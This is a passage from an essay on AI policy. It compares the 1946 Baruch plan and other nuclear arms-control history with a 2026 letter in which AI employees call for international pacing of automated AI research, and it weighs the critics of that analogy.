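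Openness also had drawbacks. The War Department's official account of the bomb helped Soviet scientists, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of it in Russian. Publishing everything therefore might not have made the world safer. The secrets that did harm were the ones that kept American officials from understanding their own position.

AI companies may be creating the same problem. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed AI's openness as an important difference from nuclear technology. The companies have since become much more secretive about their best models, and some of the most capable are available only to their own staff. Legislators deciding whether to negotiate with China need to know what those models can do, and depend on a few companies to tell them.

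### The request of 2026

In the July 2026 letter, AI company employees asked for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They asked for much less than Baruch did in his speech, and much earlier in the process. The table compares the obstacles.

| Obstacle in 1946 | Does it recur for AI in 2026? |
|---|---|
| One side had bombs and the other had none | Partly: American companies lead, but China also builds advanced models |
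| Inspectors might discover military secrets | Yes: data centres hold military and commercial secrets |
| The leading country expected to stay ahead | Yes: many American officials want to win a race |
| Peaceful and dangerous work used the same materials | Yes, to a greater degree: the same chips serve almost every use |
| The leader had to give up a finished weapon | Not under the letter, which asks only for tools |
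| The two powers had little contact or information about each other | Less: China and the United States trade heavily and know far more about each other |

Controlling AI also poses difficulties that controlling atomic energy did not. Governments would have to bind private companies as well as one another. AI development may have no natural stopping point. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after any attack, more weapons add little to its security, but nobody has identified a level of AI at which further progress stops being useful.

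That difference affects which treaty makes the best precedent. Boudreaux, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, contrasts Baruch's plan with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers agreed on that treaty when each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from more countries. In Boudreaux's view, the United States and China will probably not reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. China would see a plan that merely freezes America's lead much as Stalin saw Baruch's.

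*Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure of Baruch's plan to countries' reluctance to surrender sovereignty, and describes that surrender as largely symbolic in arms control. But the Soviet Union had more concrete worries, such as American bombers. An AI proposal that satisfied national pride but didn't protect military secrets would leave the harder problem unsolved.

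The letter's modest request is an advantage here. In 1946 five consultants had seven weeks to design a system for the whole world, and they relied on denaturing, an unproven technique. If governments now fund reliable ways to count chips and detect large training runs, future negotiators will have something better to rely on. The American government could begin this work without China's consent, so Congress can grant that part of the request by itself.

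### Does the comparison mislead?

Gibbons complains that nuclear analogies, including talk of a new Manhattan Project, misdirect AI policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who use this language assume that the government's job is to build the technology first. Gibbons instead wants the government to have time to deal with the dangers, which is close to what the July signatories asked for.

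The critics whom Hatz cites object for more general reasons. They argue that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas nuclear weapons are one kind of military device. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, that experts disagree about the risks, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably. Many of these critics oppose a particular proposal, an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They doubt that inspectors could track software as they track uranium.

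Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe precisely how AI differs. It provides warnings, since people can learn which successful nuclear policies would fail for AI. Knowing that governments once seriously discussed giving a weapon to an international body also makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to raise. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, have revived the idea of an international authority over the most dangerous AI work.

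This is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop making the comparison, but a weaker defence of any particular lesson. If both similarities and differences can yield lessons, a writer can find support in nuclear history for almost any policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan* in 1972 as a guide to the next round of missile talks with the Soviet Union, though those talks had little in common with the talks of 1946. A lesson is not worth much unless the writer can explain why the same cause would operate again.

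The way Hatz chose the 43 works also favours the analogy. The review left out works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case closely, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Most of the remaining works were by people who had already found nuclear history useful.

### Treaties and bills

Hatz sorts the works by subject into the early history of nuclear technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Scientists' lobbying of legislators has no category of its own. Zaidi and Dafoe come closest to covering it, but they are mainly interested in diplomacy. Most of the published debate about whether AI is like the bomb therefore leaves out the question that the campaign of 1945–46 raises for AI researchers.

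The usual objections to comparing AI with atomic energy matter less for lobbying than for treaties. A treaty on AI would have to control chips and software, so it may fail if they are too unlike uranium. Lobbyists have to persuade Congress, which still refers bills to committees, holds hearings and rewrites texts at the last moment. A scandal could change a bill on AI as suddenly as the Canadian spy arrests changed the atomic energy bill.

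A scientist's reason for speaking does not depend on the technology either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) still describes technically trained people as having an ethical obligation to see that society puts their work to good use. An AI researcher can accept that obligation while thinking the nuclear comparison is wrong in every technical detail.

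Hatz's reply applies less well to what the researchers should ask for, because who owns the technology affects the politics of a bill as well as its wording. The atomic scientists' main opponent was the War Department, which, as part of the government, had to accept the law once Congress passed it. AI companies can challenge a law in court, move some of their work abroad, or spend money to defeat the legislators who voted for it. They would also have a legal argument that the War Department never had, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.
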